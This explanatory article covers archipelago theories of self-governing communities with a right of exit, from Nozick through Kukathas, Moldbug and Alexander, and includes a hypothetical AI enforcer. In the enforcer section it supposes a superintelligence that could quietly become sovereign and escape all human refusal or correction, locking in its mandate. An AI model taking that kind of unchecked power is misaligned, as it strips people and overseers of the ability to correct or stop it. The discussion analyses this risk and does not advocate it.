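# AI-enforced archipelagos: self-governing communities with a guaranteed right of exit

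## What is an archipelago of communities with a right of exit?

In political philosophy, an archipelago is a world of many self-governing communities that live under one set of common rules. Each community makes its own laws, as strict or as permissive as its members accept. A single power usually keeps the communities from attacking one another and guarantees that any member may leave. Philosophers and bloggers have proposed versions of this arrangement for half a century, and some versions give the supervising role to an artificial intelligence.

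An archipelago is meant for people who disagree deeply about how to live, because a single code of law has to take sides. A law that closes shops on the Sabbath makes atheists keep a holy day, while one that lets them open denies believers a town that rests together. The usual liberal answer is the harm principle of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which permits interference with a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. In Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this principle fails to settle such disputes. Read strictly, it covers little more than violence and theft, and almost nobody wants to stop there. A looser reading adds indirect harms such as tobacco advertising, degrading media or the erosion of trust, which lets every faction describe what it dislikes as a harm. One side would ban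 gay marriage on grounds of public health, and another would ban religious schools because their pupils might grow up hateful. These arguments are rarely resolved, so in practice the stronger group wins.

Religious toleration avoided this difficulty by letting Catholics and Protestants stop fighting without first settling who was right. An archipelago extends toleration to whole ways of life. Like religious toleration, it offers little to someone who objects to what strangers do in another town.

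### Two levels of rules

An imaginary valley has three settlements. Bethel is a strict religious town that bans alcohol, requires everyone to attend worship and lets only men sit on its council. Fallow is a commune whose members own everything jointly and hand in whatever they earn. Port Mercer is a free-market city with no welfare system, no licensing and almost no taxes. Few people in any of the three would tolerate the laws of either of the others. All three must follow a few common rules: no settlement may attack or rob another, nobody may force or trick a person into joining, and nobody may stop a member from leaving. These common rules are the framework, and the settlements are the communities.

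Consent makes the two levels compatible. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its classic form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* interprets his framework as protecting the ordinary freedoms of person, property and contract, except where people give some of them up by entering a community. A man who drinks in Bethel breaks Bethel's law but not the framework's, and Bethel may fine or expel him because he accepted the ban when he joined. Even quite illiberal communities can pass this test of consent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives the minimum conditions: nobody joins through force or deceit, and anyone who becomes disenchanted can leave. The second condition matters more, because a man who joined at twenty may think differently at forty, and people born in Bethel never chose to join.

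The image of islands comes from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, whose *The liberal archipelago* (2003) makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea, and the associations are small islands that people create and move between. Norton also points out that freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom. Bethel's most obedient citizen, who would never want to leave, needs it in order to live among others who obey. Writers on the subject call the lasting coexistence of such different communities pluralism.

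The human-run versions of the idea descend from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) through Kukathas's book (2003), the "patchwork" of Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of the programmer Curtis Yarvin (2008), and Alexander's essay (2014). Versions with an AI in charge date from about 2000 to 2026. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026) covers much the same history of the human-run versions and adds the Caribbean writer Édouard Glissant.

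### Exit, its costs, and voice

Suppose that Miriam, who is 24 and grew up in Bethel, wants to live in Port Mercer. The right of exit is a member's right to leave a community without its permission. That sounds simple, but "right" can mean several things. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated them a century ago, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* applies his scheme to joining and leaving groups. Four of his positions bear on Miriam:

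- She has a permission, because she owes Bethel no duty to stay.
- She has a claim against interference. The elders must not lock the gate, and somebody may have a duty to open it if they do.
- She has a power, because her leaving changes her legal position and ends Bethel's authority over her.
- She has an immunity, because Bethel cannot vote her right away.

The elders might try to get around the immunity by having every adult swear to stay for life. Philosophers disagree about whether a free person can give up that much of her future freedom. The encyclopedia's extreme case is someone who consents to become a slave. A framework that guarantees exit has to treat the oath as unenforceable, no matter what Miriam thought when she swore it.

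Leaving would still be hard for Miriam. Her parents may never speak to her again. She cannot take her share of the family farm with her, and her training as a teacher of scripture will not help her find work in Port Mercer. Exit costs are what a person loses by leaving: property, family, work, standing, and sometimes the beliefs she lived by. Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay acknowledges that these costs weigh heavily. Neighbouring Canada is rich and mostly English-speaking, and it has policies many Americans say they prefer, yet almost no Americans move there.

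Philosophers disagree about whether people still have a right of exit when they would lose a great deal by leaving. Kukathas holds that a person whom nobody physically restrains is free to leave, however much she would lose. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but find this right inadequate, because freedom from coercion on the way out is of little use to someone who lacks the means to go. On Kukathas's view, the enforcer only has to make sure that nobody stops Miriam from leaving. If Baccarini and Perhat are right, someone also has to make sure she has the means to leave, which calls for a more active enforcer.

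Miriam could instead stay and campaign for women to sit on the council, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and says the two are not mutually exclusive. They can reinforce each other, since the council may listen more closely to people who could leave. But they can also conflict, since the first to leave are often the people who would have argued hardest. Heins (2020) quotes Hirschman's recollection that most young German Jews, himself included, emigrated after Hitler took power and left behind a "severely weakened" community. Hirschman did not think staying would have helped, because effective voice had become impossible either way, but he suspected that buried guilt about leaving lay behind his book on exit and voice.

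The political theorist Susan Moller Okin raised a related objection on behalf of women in traditional cultures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on association. She asked why the person with the grievance should be the one who has to leave. A devout woman may want a say in her church far more than she wants to leave it. An archipelago guarantees that she can leave, but whether she gets a say depends on the community.

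### Exit, admission and secession

A right to leave Bethel does not include a right to enter Port Mercer. The encyclopedia's entry divides freedom of association into the rights to exclude others, to exit, and to run the group's own affairs. None of these rights obliges anyone to admit a person, so someone whom every group excludes gets almost nothing from them. Similarly, a person who leaves one country must enter the jurisdiction of another, and can do so only if that country admits her. *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas, 2013) appears in a discussion that likewise makes the right of exit depend on both the group a person wishes to leave and the society she wishes to enter.

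Communities need some control over membership to stay what they are, so most of the time they must be able to decide whom to admit. Requiring every community to admit anyone who wants to join is the obvious repair, but it would wreck the design. If Bethel had to accept a few hundred brewers from Port Mercer, it would soon become a different community.

How far that control can go depends on what kind of thing a community is. The philosopher Christopher Wellman has argued that legitimate states may turn immigrants away as part of their freedom of association. Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, objects that Wellman relies on a conception of collective rights that does not fit a state. The communities of an archipelago fall between a club and a state. People join them by choice, at least in the first generation, as they would a club. But unlike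 a chess club, a town that rejects Miriam denies her a place to live. If Port Mercer and Fallow both turn her down, and the valley has no free land left, she has the right to leave Bethel but nowhere to go. To address this, Alexander gave his archipelago a capital that must admit anyone who asks.

Secession is different again, because a whole community leaves the framework. Suppose that Bethel's council, tired of losing its young people, declares that the town no longer belongs to the common arrangement, will pay nothing towards the valley's guards and will ignore their orders. This can be mistaken for exit on a larger scale. One contributor to the LessWrong thread *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* conflates the two, counting the secession of California or Texas from the United States as a step towards the archipelago.

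It would be such a step in one respect, because there would be more separate jurisdictions to choose from. However, Miriam's neighbours keep all their rights when she leaves Bethel, whereas if Bethel leaves the framework, everyone still in the town loses the outside guarantee that they may move away, including those who voted against seceding. A framework therefore cannot promise both an unconditional right for communities to secede and a guaranteed right of exit for their members. It could let a town secede after giving every resident the chance to move out, but this would not protect children born there afterwards.

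Nozick's theory also involves compulsion. He imagined private protection agencies growing into a state and asked what happens to "independents" who never join the dominant one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agency may forbid independents to enforce their own justice against its clients, but it owes them protection in return. People who never agreed to the arrangement are still subject to it. So an archipelago is voluntary at the level of communities but compulsory at the level of the framework. Miriam can leave Bethel, but neither she nor Bethel can escape whoever upholds the framework. Self-rule therefore has to mean both that a community decides its own affairs and that it has some say in the framework.

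### The enforcer, and the people who can refuse it

The enforcer is whoever upholds the framework, by force if necessary. It might be a state, a federation or a machine. Its mandate is the list of things it may and must do. Nozick's mandate is close to that of a minimal or "night-watchman" state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. Alexander's is longer and also covers pollution, unwanted broadcasts and the upbringing of children. A few versions try to do without a central power. Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago*, describes competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them, and Nozick himself allowed that his framework might lack a central authority. But if Bethel stops its members from leaving, somebody still has to enforce their right of exit.

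Enforcing the right of exit takes many people when the enforcers are human. An inspector has to find out that the elders are holding Miriam, a judge has to rule that this breaks the framework, and soldiers have to march to Bethel and face whoever stands at the gate. Taxpayers pay for all of it. In Alexander's version, the communities supply both the money and the army. Any of these people can refuse. Soldiers with cousins in Bethel may decline to fire on it, and a valley that thinks its guards have begun to abuse their power can stop paying them. The communities also let people organise their refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one of the main functions of associations between the individual and the state is to make it easier to resist a government that goes wrong.

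This dependence restrains a human enforcer whatever its mandate. But the restraint is unreliable, and it can also stop the enforcer from doing its proper job. A soldier who refuses to burn Bethel may also refuse to help Miriam leave it, especially if he agrees with her father.

The enforcer could instead be a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, including strategy and persuasion. If it controlled its own sensors, machines and power supply, it could notice the locked gate, decide that the framework forbade it, and open it without human help. An AI that still relied on human engineers and power stations would be closer to a human enforcer. Miriam would no longer have to hope that the guards took her side. But the valley's residents could no longer block enforcement by refusing to cooperate, so a mistake in the mandate could stay in force permanently.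 This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change.

One response is to build the refusal into the AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. A passage quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. The comparison only partly applies to an archipelago. An army has thousands of soldiers who grew up in different homes, and many of them have to obey a bad order for it to be carried out. Copies of one model share the same training, and if that training went wrong, they might all go wrong together. The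 passage also concerns an AI that refuses to serve people who are grabbing power. In the valley, the AI would hold the power itself, and there might be nobody left who could refuse it.

The AI could then do what its mandate requires and no more. It would open the gate for Miriam, keep Port Mercer's militia out of Fallow, and leave the three settlements to run their own affairs more securely than any human guard could have managed. Or it could become the sovereign, with the final say in disputes about authority and the means to enforce its decisions. It would decide which pressures on Miriam count as force, whether Bethel's schools keep their pupils from leaving, and what the framework means when the settlements disagree about it, and no one could overrule it. The councils would go on meeting in either case, and on most days their members might be unable to tell whether the AI had become sovereign.

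## Why did Nozick think utopia is a framework of many communities?

The valley's two levels of rules go back to a thought experiment Nozick first presented in 1969, at an American philosophers' symposium on utopia. It became the last chapter of his 1974 book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The earlier chapters defend the minimal state as the only kind that violates nobody's rights. Nozick admitted in the preface that such a state might seem "pale and unexciting", but he hoped to show that it is also the part of the utopian tradition worth keeping. He meant the utopia argument to work without his theory of rights, so that readers who rejected the theory would still have a reason to accept the minimal state.

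### Imagining worlds and leaving them

On the simplest definition, utopia is the best world anyone can imagine. Because different people will imagine different worlds, Nozick's chapter *A Framework for Utopia* (1974) gives everyone the power to create a world by imagining it. If Ada imagines a world, it comes into existence with whatever people she has put in it, including people who never lived. Each of them has the same power, so anyone who prefers a different world can imagine it and move there. The inhabitants of that new world can do the same, and Ada may abandon hers if too many people leave. This continues until, perhaps, some worlds remain that nobody wants to leave.

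Nozick calls those worlds stable, meaning that none of their inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. A world lasts only if its inhabitants, who can also imagine other worlds and leave for them, choose to stay. Ada's neighbour Ben might prefer a world where a thousand admirers wait on him, but that world doesn't count because the admirers would soon imagine something better for themselves and leave.

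Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave for any other such world. If some of them may not leave, he calls it an "east-berlin", after the half of Berlin whose government walled its people in. The fact that people stay in an east-berlin doesn't show whether they like living there.

The definition of stability is circular, because whether one world is stable depends on whether others are. Nozick noticed this but did not pursue it. Ralf Bader's reconstruction of the argument, *The framework for utopia*, treats the circularity as harmless because at worst it produces an endless chain of conditions. But it also seems to leave some cases undecided. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each containing Ada and Ben, and Ada prefers the first while Ben prefers the second. If the first is stable, Ada's preference for it makes the second unstable, which leaves Ben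 with no stable alternative to the first. The same reasoning works in reverse. Either world can therefore count as stable if the other does not, and the definition doesn't determine which one is.

### What each member receives

Ada cannot remain an absolute monarch for long, because her subjects would imagine the same world without her and move there together. More generally, no group inside a stable association could make all its members better off by leaving to form its own association. Similarly, economists say that a division of goods is in the "core" if no coalition could do better for all its members using only what it already has. Nozick hoped that the mathematics of the core would carry over to his model, though he warned that the model was too complicated for a direct transfer.

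The next step concerns what each person gets. When Ada's companions decide whether to stay with her, they face the same choice as an existing group deciding whether to admit her. They will have her only if

what they gain from her membership ≥ what they give up to get her.

Suppose Ada is a doctor whose presence is worth 100 to the other members of an association. If she demands 120, they are better off without her. If they offer her 60, another association that values her equally can offer 70 and still gain, and a third can offer 80. The associations cannot agree to keep their offers low, because she can always imagine one more bidder. The offers rise towards 100, which is her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to everyone else. Firms competing for a worker bid up wages in the same way. The members of an association may instead unanimously adopt another rule, such as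 equal shares, and anyone who dislikes the rule can leave.

Nozick called this argument intuitive and offered no proof, and the result cannot hold in every case. For example, if two people earn 100 by carrying a piano that neither could lift alone, each one's help is worth the full 100 to the other, but they cannot both be paid 100. The result is more plausible when each person is a small part of a large market.

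Nozick himself gave a harder case, in which no finite community is stable. If a community of *n* people produces benefits worth *n*² and shares them equally, each member gets *n*, so everyone always has a reason to move somewhere bigger. He thought stability was more likely once people could benefit from one another's company while barely burdening anyone. Ada, for example, might gain a great deal from living among good musicians who would have played anyway. He therefore expected stable associations to contain people with many different talents, because few would choose to be the one gifted person among admirers.

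Ada could cheat by imagining people who want nothing except to serve her, since they would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids imagining people so that, by logic or by causal laws the imaginer knows, they must most want to live in that world or obey a particular person. The real-world version of the argument has no such rule, even though actual communities bring up children and constantly shape what people want. Bader observes that this version only compares people's present preferences with the communities they live in. A town that brainwashed its dissenters into contentment would therefore pass this test.

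### From imagined worlds to actual communities

In the actual world, communities take the place of associations. People found them, join them if the members agree, change them and leave. Nozick listed several ways in which this arrangement is worse than the imagined one. People can't create the companions they want, so someone who wants to live in a town of vegetarian chess players may find only four others. Real communities also have borders to defend and quarrels to settle, whereas imagined worlds affect each other only by competing for members. Learning what other places are like and moving there takes money and effort. Some communities will also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, which is most troubling when those members are children.

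These differences weaken the model's central inference. In an imagined world, people who stay must think they have nowhere better to go. But a family may stay in Bethel because it loves the town or because it cannot afford to move, and Bethel looks equally stable either way. Bader proposes counting only the stability that would remain if nobody were coerced and moving cost nothing. That repairs the theory, but nobody can observe that stability directly, so a low rate of departure from a real community is weak evidence that the community suits its members.

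Nozick also conceded that coming closer to the model might make things worse. When some of an ideal's conditions can't be met, meeting as many of the others as possible can do more harm than deliberately breaking a few. Economists study this problem as the theory of the second best. Nozick claimed only to make a case that the framework was better than arrangements further from the model.

A community can also change after people have joined it. Suppose that Fallow, after thirty years, votes to ban music. It is fair to tell a newcomer who dislikes the ban not to join, but harsh to tell a founder who has spent her working life there to leave. Nozick suggested that people could protect themselves by joining under a contract that requires the community to compensate them if it later departs from an agreed structure. They could then use the money to move. This helps adults who can negotiate when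 they join, but not people born in the community, who never signed a contract.

Members may have no vote either. In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick denied that people have a right to a say in every decision that greatly affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects them all, but they do not get to vote on it. He applied the same reasoning to a privately owned town, whose residents have no right to a say in running it unless the owner's rules give them one. Contracts and the ability to leave protect members instead.

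Communities may restrict their members in ways that a nation may not. They can censor books, regulate sex and redistribute income, and a commune need not let members stay if they opt out of sharing. If almost everyone joined such communes, a person with no other kind of community to join would have to conform, but Nozick thought nobody would have violated that person's rights.

Nozick considered several explanations for why Fallow may do this when a nation may not. He decided that neither the number of available alternatives nor the burden of letting people opt out explained the difference. He settled on the fact that members of a small community meet face to face and cannot avoid a neighbour's nonconformity. They may also own their land jointly. He knew that this left gaps. He asked whether a village majority that may ban nudity on the public streets because it offends them may also require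 everyone to wear a badge proving that they have given to the needy, and said that he had no clear answer. The explanation hardly covers Port Mercer, a city where most residents never meet each other, and many of the communities in later archipelagos are larger still.

### Why many communities rather than one

Nozick wanted many communities mainly because people differ. He listed some forty people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Henry Ford and the anarchist Emma Goldman, and invited readers to describe the one society that would be best for all of them, including whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. His claim does not depend on values being subjective. Each person may have an objectively best life, but different people's best lives may need different surroundings. Several very different lives may also tie for best.

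This argument is a stronger case for variety than for separation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it puzzling that Nozick expected people to seek out others like themselves, so that the differences would lie between communities and not within them. A big, tolerant city can house a monk and a banker on the same street. Separate communities work better when a way of life needs the neighbours to take part, as when residents want their whole town to rest on the Sabbath.

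People who share the same values still have to trade them off, since no town can maximize both safety and adventure. Nozick saw little reason to expect everyone to agree on a single balance. If each person can choose the closest match from a range of communities, more people will get close to what they want than if there were only one kind.

In his third argument, Nozick supposes that one society is best for everybody. Even then, people would have to find out what it is like. With what he calls a design device, they work out the best society and then build it. He compares them to cavemen trying to decide on the best possible society for all time. With a filter device, people start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. This requires less knowledge, because people can often recognise that a community is failing without being able to specify a good one.

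In Nozick's framework, monks, libertines, capitalists, communists and anyone else with a plan for a community may try to recruit members. People then live in these communities, and leave or change the ones that disappoint them. This filters the designs. Successful patterns spread, and experience of them suggests better ones. As the alternatives improve, people reject arrangements they would once have accepted. They can also revive a discarded idea when circumstances change, which biological evolution cannot easily do. Nozick insisted that people must try the ideas in real life, not just simulate them on a computer. He also doubted that anyone could program a filter in advance to reject exactly the right things, because people usually recognise an exception to a rule only when they meet it. If he was right, an enforcer's mandate written once and for all would probably miss some exceptions.

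The filtering argument is the best of the three, since it holds even for readers who believe in one ideal society. But the filter keeps communities whose members stay, and if moving is expensive, these will include communities that people would gladly leave. There may also be too few experiments, because Nozick's framework leaves people free to stagnate. Bader points out that a state that paid people to try new arrangements might find good ones sooner, but would no longer be minimal. Nozick accepted that the merits of filtering do not single out his framework.

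Four years after the book, Nozick cited Israel's kibbutzim, which are collective farms or settlements, as real-world evidence. About six per cent of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live on one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he took this as a fair indication of how many people would choose socialism over a reasonable alternative. The figure is better evidence about kibbutzim than about socialism, since a different sort of commune might have attracted more or fewer people. Nozick also concluded from it that socialists are tempted to use force because they suspect too few people will volunteer.

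### Which utopians can live under the framework?

Nozick divided utopians by how they treat people who disagree with them. An existential utopian wants a certain kind of community to exist for those who would like to live in it. A missionary utopian hopes everyone will adopt it, but only by persuasion. An imperialistic utopian is prepared to force everyone into it. A member of Fallow who is happy for other towns to keep private property is existential, a Bethel preacher who hopes to convert the whole valley is a missionary, and a Port Mercer militiaman who wants to break up the commune at gunpoint is an imperialist.

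Existential utopians can support the framework fully, and missionaries can support it too, though the variety it allows will not appeal to them. Nozick thought that nearly all utopians would eventually accept it, because each believes that good and rational people would freely choose the pattern he favors. The exception is someone who thinks that people are corrupt, will never choose what is best for them, and cannot be reformed, and who therefore has to support permanent compulsion.

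Imperialists oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them, so its claim to neutrality is doubtful. Fowler's *Stability and Utopia* (1980), an early and hostile critique, objects in a passage quoted by Bader that the communities will see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Free movement is itself an ideal, and communities that despise it must still allow it. This also limits what Nozick's idea of stability can establish. He calls a community stable when its members would not rather be in another, but an imperialist would rather live under a different framework altogether. Every community could therefore be stable while some people wait for a chance to overthrow the rules between them.

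Bader replies that Fowler misunderstood what the framework excludes. It forbids imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities, so the militiamen may run their own town on the principles they would like to impose on Fallow. Bader grants that the framework is imposed on people who prefer another one, but the same would be true of any framework. He then argues that people's preferences about their own community have a better claim to count than their preferences about how others live, because only the former could in principle all be satisfied together. If utopia has to be best for each person, it can include only preferences about one's own community. Bader therefore doesn't need to assume that coercion is wrong.

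This deals with the militiaman, but it works less well for Bethel. The elders' wish to keep young people in the town is about their own community, but it conflicts with Miriam's wish to leave. In principle they could have such a town if they found enough young people who wanted to stay, but the valley may not contain them. Bader himself describes a similar case, in which a community can survive only if one reluctant member remains. Forcing that person to stay gives everyone else the community they like best, and it may be the better outcome if we simply count satisfied preferences. So guaranteeing that Miriam may leave does seem to need a moral premise after all, namely that the elders may not use her for their own ends.

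The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers Nozick a different defence. Nobody knows which society is best, so a sensible imperialist should prefer voluntary experiments to forcing everyone into what may be a mistake. One could object that wars also teach us something, namely which communities can defend themselves. The encyclopedia answers that peaceful communities learn something similar by discovering how to protect the framework together. That gives peaceful communities a reason to cooperate, but it probably wouldn't persuade a conqueror who is sure of his cause.

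### Is the framework the same thing as the minimal state?

Nozick ended the chapter by declaring the framework "equivalent to the minimal state". He had already derived that state from a world with no government, in an argument that Mark Friedman summarizes in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. People hire protective agencies to defend them and settle their disputes. Nozick considered protection a natural monopoly because clients want an agency that can enforce its decisions against the others. They gradually move to the strongest agency, until it dominates the territory. It then forbids people who haven't joined from enforcing justice themselves, but extends its protection to them. This makes it a minimal state, although nobody planned one. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise this way without wronging anyone, and did not claim that any actual state began like this.

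The two arguments do not quite reach the same conclusion, because a minimal state is a central authority and the framework might not have one. According to Bader, the utopian argument sets only an upper limit on the state. Any state that dictates what communities may be like will rule out somebody's utopia, but the argument does not show that a weaker state, or none, would do worse. The argument also lacks an account of property. Nozick's authority needs one to stop communities from seizing each other's assets, since communities such as Fallow and Port Mercer disagree about who owns what. The argument does not even forbid murder, since a town that killed its dissenters would contain only satisfied people. Nozick's theory of rights does forbid it, but the utopian argument was supposed to work without that theory.

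Nozick's theory of rights and his utopian argument conflict most sharply over exit. Suppose that Miriam, as an adult, had promised Bethel ten years of teaching in return for her training. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the contract binds her, and Bader notes that using force to hold her to it would not count as coercion. Under the utopian argument, she ought to be able to leave because she no longer thinks the community is best for her. Nozick mentioned a case like this and said only that the principles would be complicated. Elsewhere in the chapter, he said that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and that individuals could sign away their freedom under the framework altogether. A guaranteed right of exit rules out enforcing such contracts or the elders' lifelong oath.

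The enforcer's duties also go beyond those of a night-watchman. In Nozick's own sketch, it must decide what departing members owe, what they may take with them, and what to do about people who leave to escape punishment. Someone must also make sure that children learn of other ways of life, even if their community objects, and that task is hard to describe as protection against force, theft or fraud. Bader adds that people can be trapped in second-best communities by moving costs, by mistaken beliefs, by weakness of will, or because each is waiting for the others to move first. A state that subsidised moving might therefore bring the valley closer to Nozick's utopia than a minimal one would. Whether it would is an empirical question that Nozick's argument cannot settle. Bader seems right to conclude that the chapter is best read as extra support for a state that Nozick had defended on other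 grounds.

Kukathas attacked the equivalence from the opposite direction in a 2011 essay, "E Pluribus Plurum", which Friedman summarises and disputes. In Kukathas's view, people could achieve Nozick's utopia only outside a state. A state's taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus. A state that guarantees exit has to decide how easy leaving should be, and may decide badly. It also has its own interests and way of life, and the force to defend them, so it will never be merely a framework.

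Friedman replies that Kukathas misreads Nozick, who was describing an ideal state with a limited charter. The bad behaviour of actual states does not refute that ideal. If decent people would bargain their way out of anarchy, as they do in Nozick's story of the agencies, nobody could force them back into it without violating their rights. Friedman adds that real anarchy tends to be violent. These are good reasons to doubt that anarchy would serve the communities better, but they do not answer the point about exit, because even a perfectly behaved state would have to decide how much help Miriam gets, and Bethel and Port Mercer would want different answers.

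Nozick had argued in the earlier chapter that a minimal state is unlikely to serve its own interests because it has no power to enrich some people at the expense of others, and so is hardly worth capturing. This is true only of the state's lawful powers. An army strong enough to force open Bethel's gates could also seize its grain, whatever the state's charter allowed. Nozick acknowledged that controlling such a powerful authority was a difficult and important problem, but he left it to the existing literature on federations and on checks and balances, and said he had nothing special to add.

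## How did later versions change the enforcer?

Three writers after Nozick gave the enforcer different roles. Kukathas gave authorities almost no power inside communities. Moldbug put nobody above his city-states, and Alexander invented a world government with a long list of jobs.

### Kukathas: authorities that leave communities alone

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas asks how people can live together when they disagree about what justice requires. He thinks few things are worse than having to act against one's conscience. His archipelago resembles the society of states, in which France and Japan deal with each other under common rules although neither governs the other. Its communities also tolerate one another without sharing a purpose.

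An authority that corrected injustice inside Bethel would have to apply somebody's idea of injustice, which the people of Bethel might sincerely reject. Kukathas therefore gives outsiders very little right to intervene. They may not make the elders seat women on the council or teach science in the school. He accepts that some communities will leave children unschooled or refuse them conventional medical care, and many critics consider this reason enough to reject the theory. He answers in part that the power to intervene is also dangerous. States have often persecuted minorities in the name of improving them, and a village's mistake harms fewer people than the same mistake by a government that rules every village.

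The right to leave protects adults better than children. A six-year-old girl who hates Bethel cannot leave, and if nobody teaches her to read, she will find it harder to leave at eighteen. Alexander later called children his enforcer's most important task.

### Patchwork: competition in place of an enforcer

Moldbug's "Patchwork: A Positive Vision" (2008, reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*) proposes replacing existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries. A joint-stock corporation, which he calls a realm, owns each one and runs it for profit. Moldbug describes the design as all exit and no voice, meaning that residents have no vote and should move if they dislike the government.

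A realm makes money by raising the value of its land, so Moldbug expects it to provide safe streets and fair courts for the same reason a hotel provides clean sheets. The shareholders appoint a chief executive, the Delegate, who has total power over the territory, but a majority of them can dismiss the Delegate at any time.

Moldbug proposed a cryptographic safeguard in case a Delegate with an army refused to step down. The shareholders hold pieces of a secret key, which works only when enough of them combine their pieces. They must use it regularly to renew the Delegate's authority, which then passes down the ranks to electronic locks on individual weapons. If the Delegate rebels, the shareholders authorise someone else, and only the troops who remain loyal have working guns. Moldbug thought the changeover might take a few days.

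The locks protect the shareholders from their own army, but they do not protect the residents. They also remove a protection that residents of ordinary states have, because soldiers who refused to fire on a crowd could not turn their weapons against the Delegate who gave the order.

Moldbug put no court or federation above the realms because he thought no sovereign can be subject to law. Somebody has to judge and enforce the law, he argued, and whoever does so is the real sovereign. If a supreme court can overrule the government, then the court rules. By this reasoning, an authority able to make every realm let its residents leave would itself be an unlimited government over all of them. He probably overstates the point, because a court, a parliament and an army can each block the others without any of them winning every dispute. But anyone who adds an enforcer to guarantee exit still has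 to explain what would restrain it.

In a patchwork, a resident's right to leave rests on a contract with the realm. Moldbug expected every such contract to let residents leave with their assets for any realm that would accept them, perhaps with an exception for people facing criminal proceedings. He conceded that residents could not enforce the contract, and relied on the profit motive to stop realms from closing their borders and turning residents into slaves. He argued that if a realm did so, tourists would stay away, newcomers would stop buying property, and the captives would work badly. His example was Korea, where the North was more industrialised than the South before the war and is now worth far less.

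The Korean example also shows the weakness of the mechanism. Closing the border has been ruinous for North Korea, yet its government has kept it closed for more than seventy years. Shareholders would presumably care more about the losses, but a narrower restriction might still be profitable. Suppose a company ran Port Mercer and forbade only its forty best surgeons to leave. Tourists would hardly notice, and patients might approve. Competition discourages mistreatment that would scare away a realm's future customers, but it does little to protect a small group whose captivity suits everyone else.

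Econlib (2008) objected to Moldbug's idea of corporate government a few months before he published "Patchwork". It argued that corporations run tolerably well because competitors drive out the bad ones, and that a monopoly seeking profit will govern no better than one seeking re-election. Having many thousands of realms answers this objection for people choosing where to live, but a realm that does not let its residents leave is still a monopoly for them.

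Moldbug's system promised everyone a right to leave, but poor people could use it only if another realm would admit them. He imagined a realm called Friscorp that owns San Francisco and admits anyone who is not dangerous and can afford to live there. It would sell the slums and displace their residents, who would be free to move to any realm willing to take them. He conceded that no realm would want people who cost more than they brought in, and that a design with no place for them was "simply inconsistent with reality". In the next instalment he proposed sealing such people in individual cells with a virtual-reality connection, as a humane alternative to killing them.

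Alexander later wrote in *Moldbug Sold Out* (Astral Codex Ten) that the original scheme was great "at least as speculative fiction". He complained that Yarvin's more recent politics kept the optimism about autocrats but dropped the conditions meant to make them safe.

### UniGov and its nine duties

Alexander's own archipelago, described in a Slate Star Codex essay, begins with a wizard who gives a map of undiscovered islands and a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. He does not want to rule, so he gathers the colonies into a united government called UniGov. UniGov has nine duties, each dealing with a way that a right to leave could fail on its own.

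1. **Stopping war.** Every community contributes to a common army, which defeats anyone who invades another community. Miriam gains little by moving to Fallow if Port Mercer can conquer it the following year.
2. **Policing harms that cross borders.** Alexander's example is carbon emissions, and UniGov sends the army against communities that refuse to cut them. People can leave a smoky town, but they cannot leave the climate.
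3. **Blocking unwanted media.** Each community decides how much information it will receive from the others, and nobody may broadcast to it or import televisions against its wishes. Otherwise people could move away from something they hated and find that it had followed them.
4. **Providing free passage.** Anyone who wants to leave can go to a nearby UniGov embassy, ask for a ticket and fly out the next day. This helps people who have no money and people whose neighbours are trying to stop them.
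5. **Regulating child-rearing.** UniGov enforces strict laws on how communities bring up children, because an abused child may not know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray her family.
6. **Teaching a compulsory class.** A UniGov representative tells every child about the other communities, gives her a basic picture of the world and explains where to ask for a way out. She could not choose a place she had never heard of.
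7. **Keeping a capital open to all.** UniGov runs the capital itself as an inoffensive default, and it comes first on the list that children learn. People whom every other community rejects can live there.
8. **Supplying ships to founders.** People who like none of the existing communities can gather supporters and settle uninhabited land.
9. **Taxing people who leave after taking benefits.** This duty exists because leaving can be too easy.

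Under the ninth duty, UniGov makes families that live in a town only while their child is at school go on paying extra tax in their new homes. Suppose a town spends 8,000 a year on each pupil for twelve years, or 96,000 in all, and pays for it with an extra tax of 3,000 a year on every household. A household with one child that stays for forty years pays 120,000, which more than covers the cost. A household that arrives when the child starts school and leaves when she finishes pays only 36,000, so other households must pay the remaining 60,000. If many families do this, the town has to raise its taxes, which gives the remaining families a reason to leave as well.

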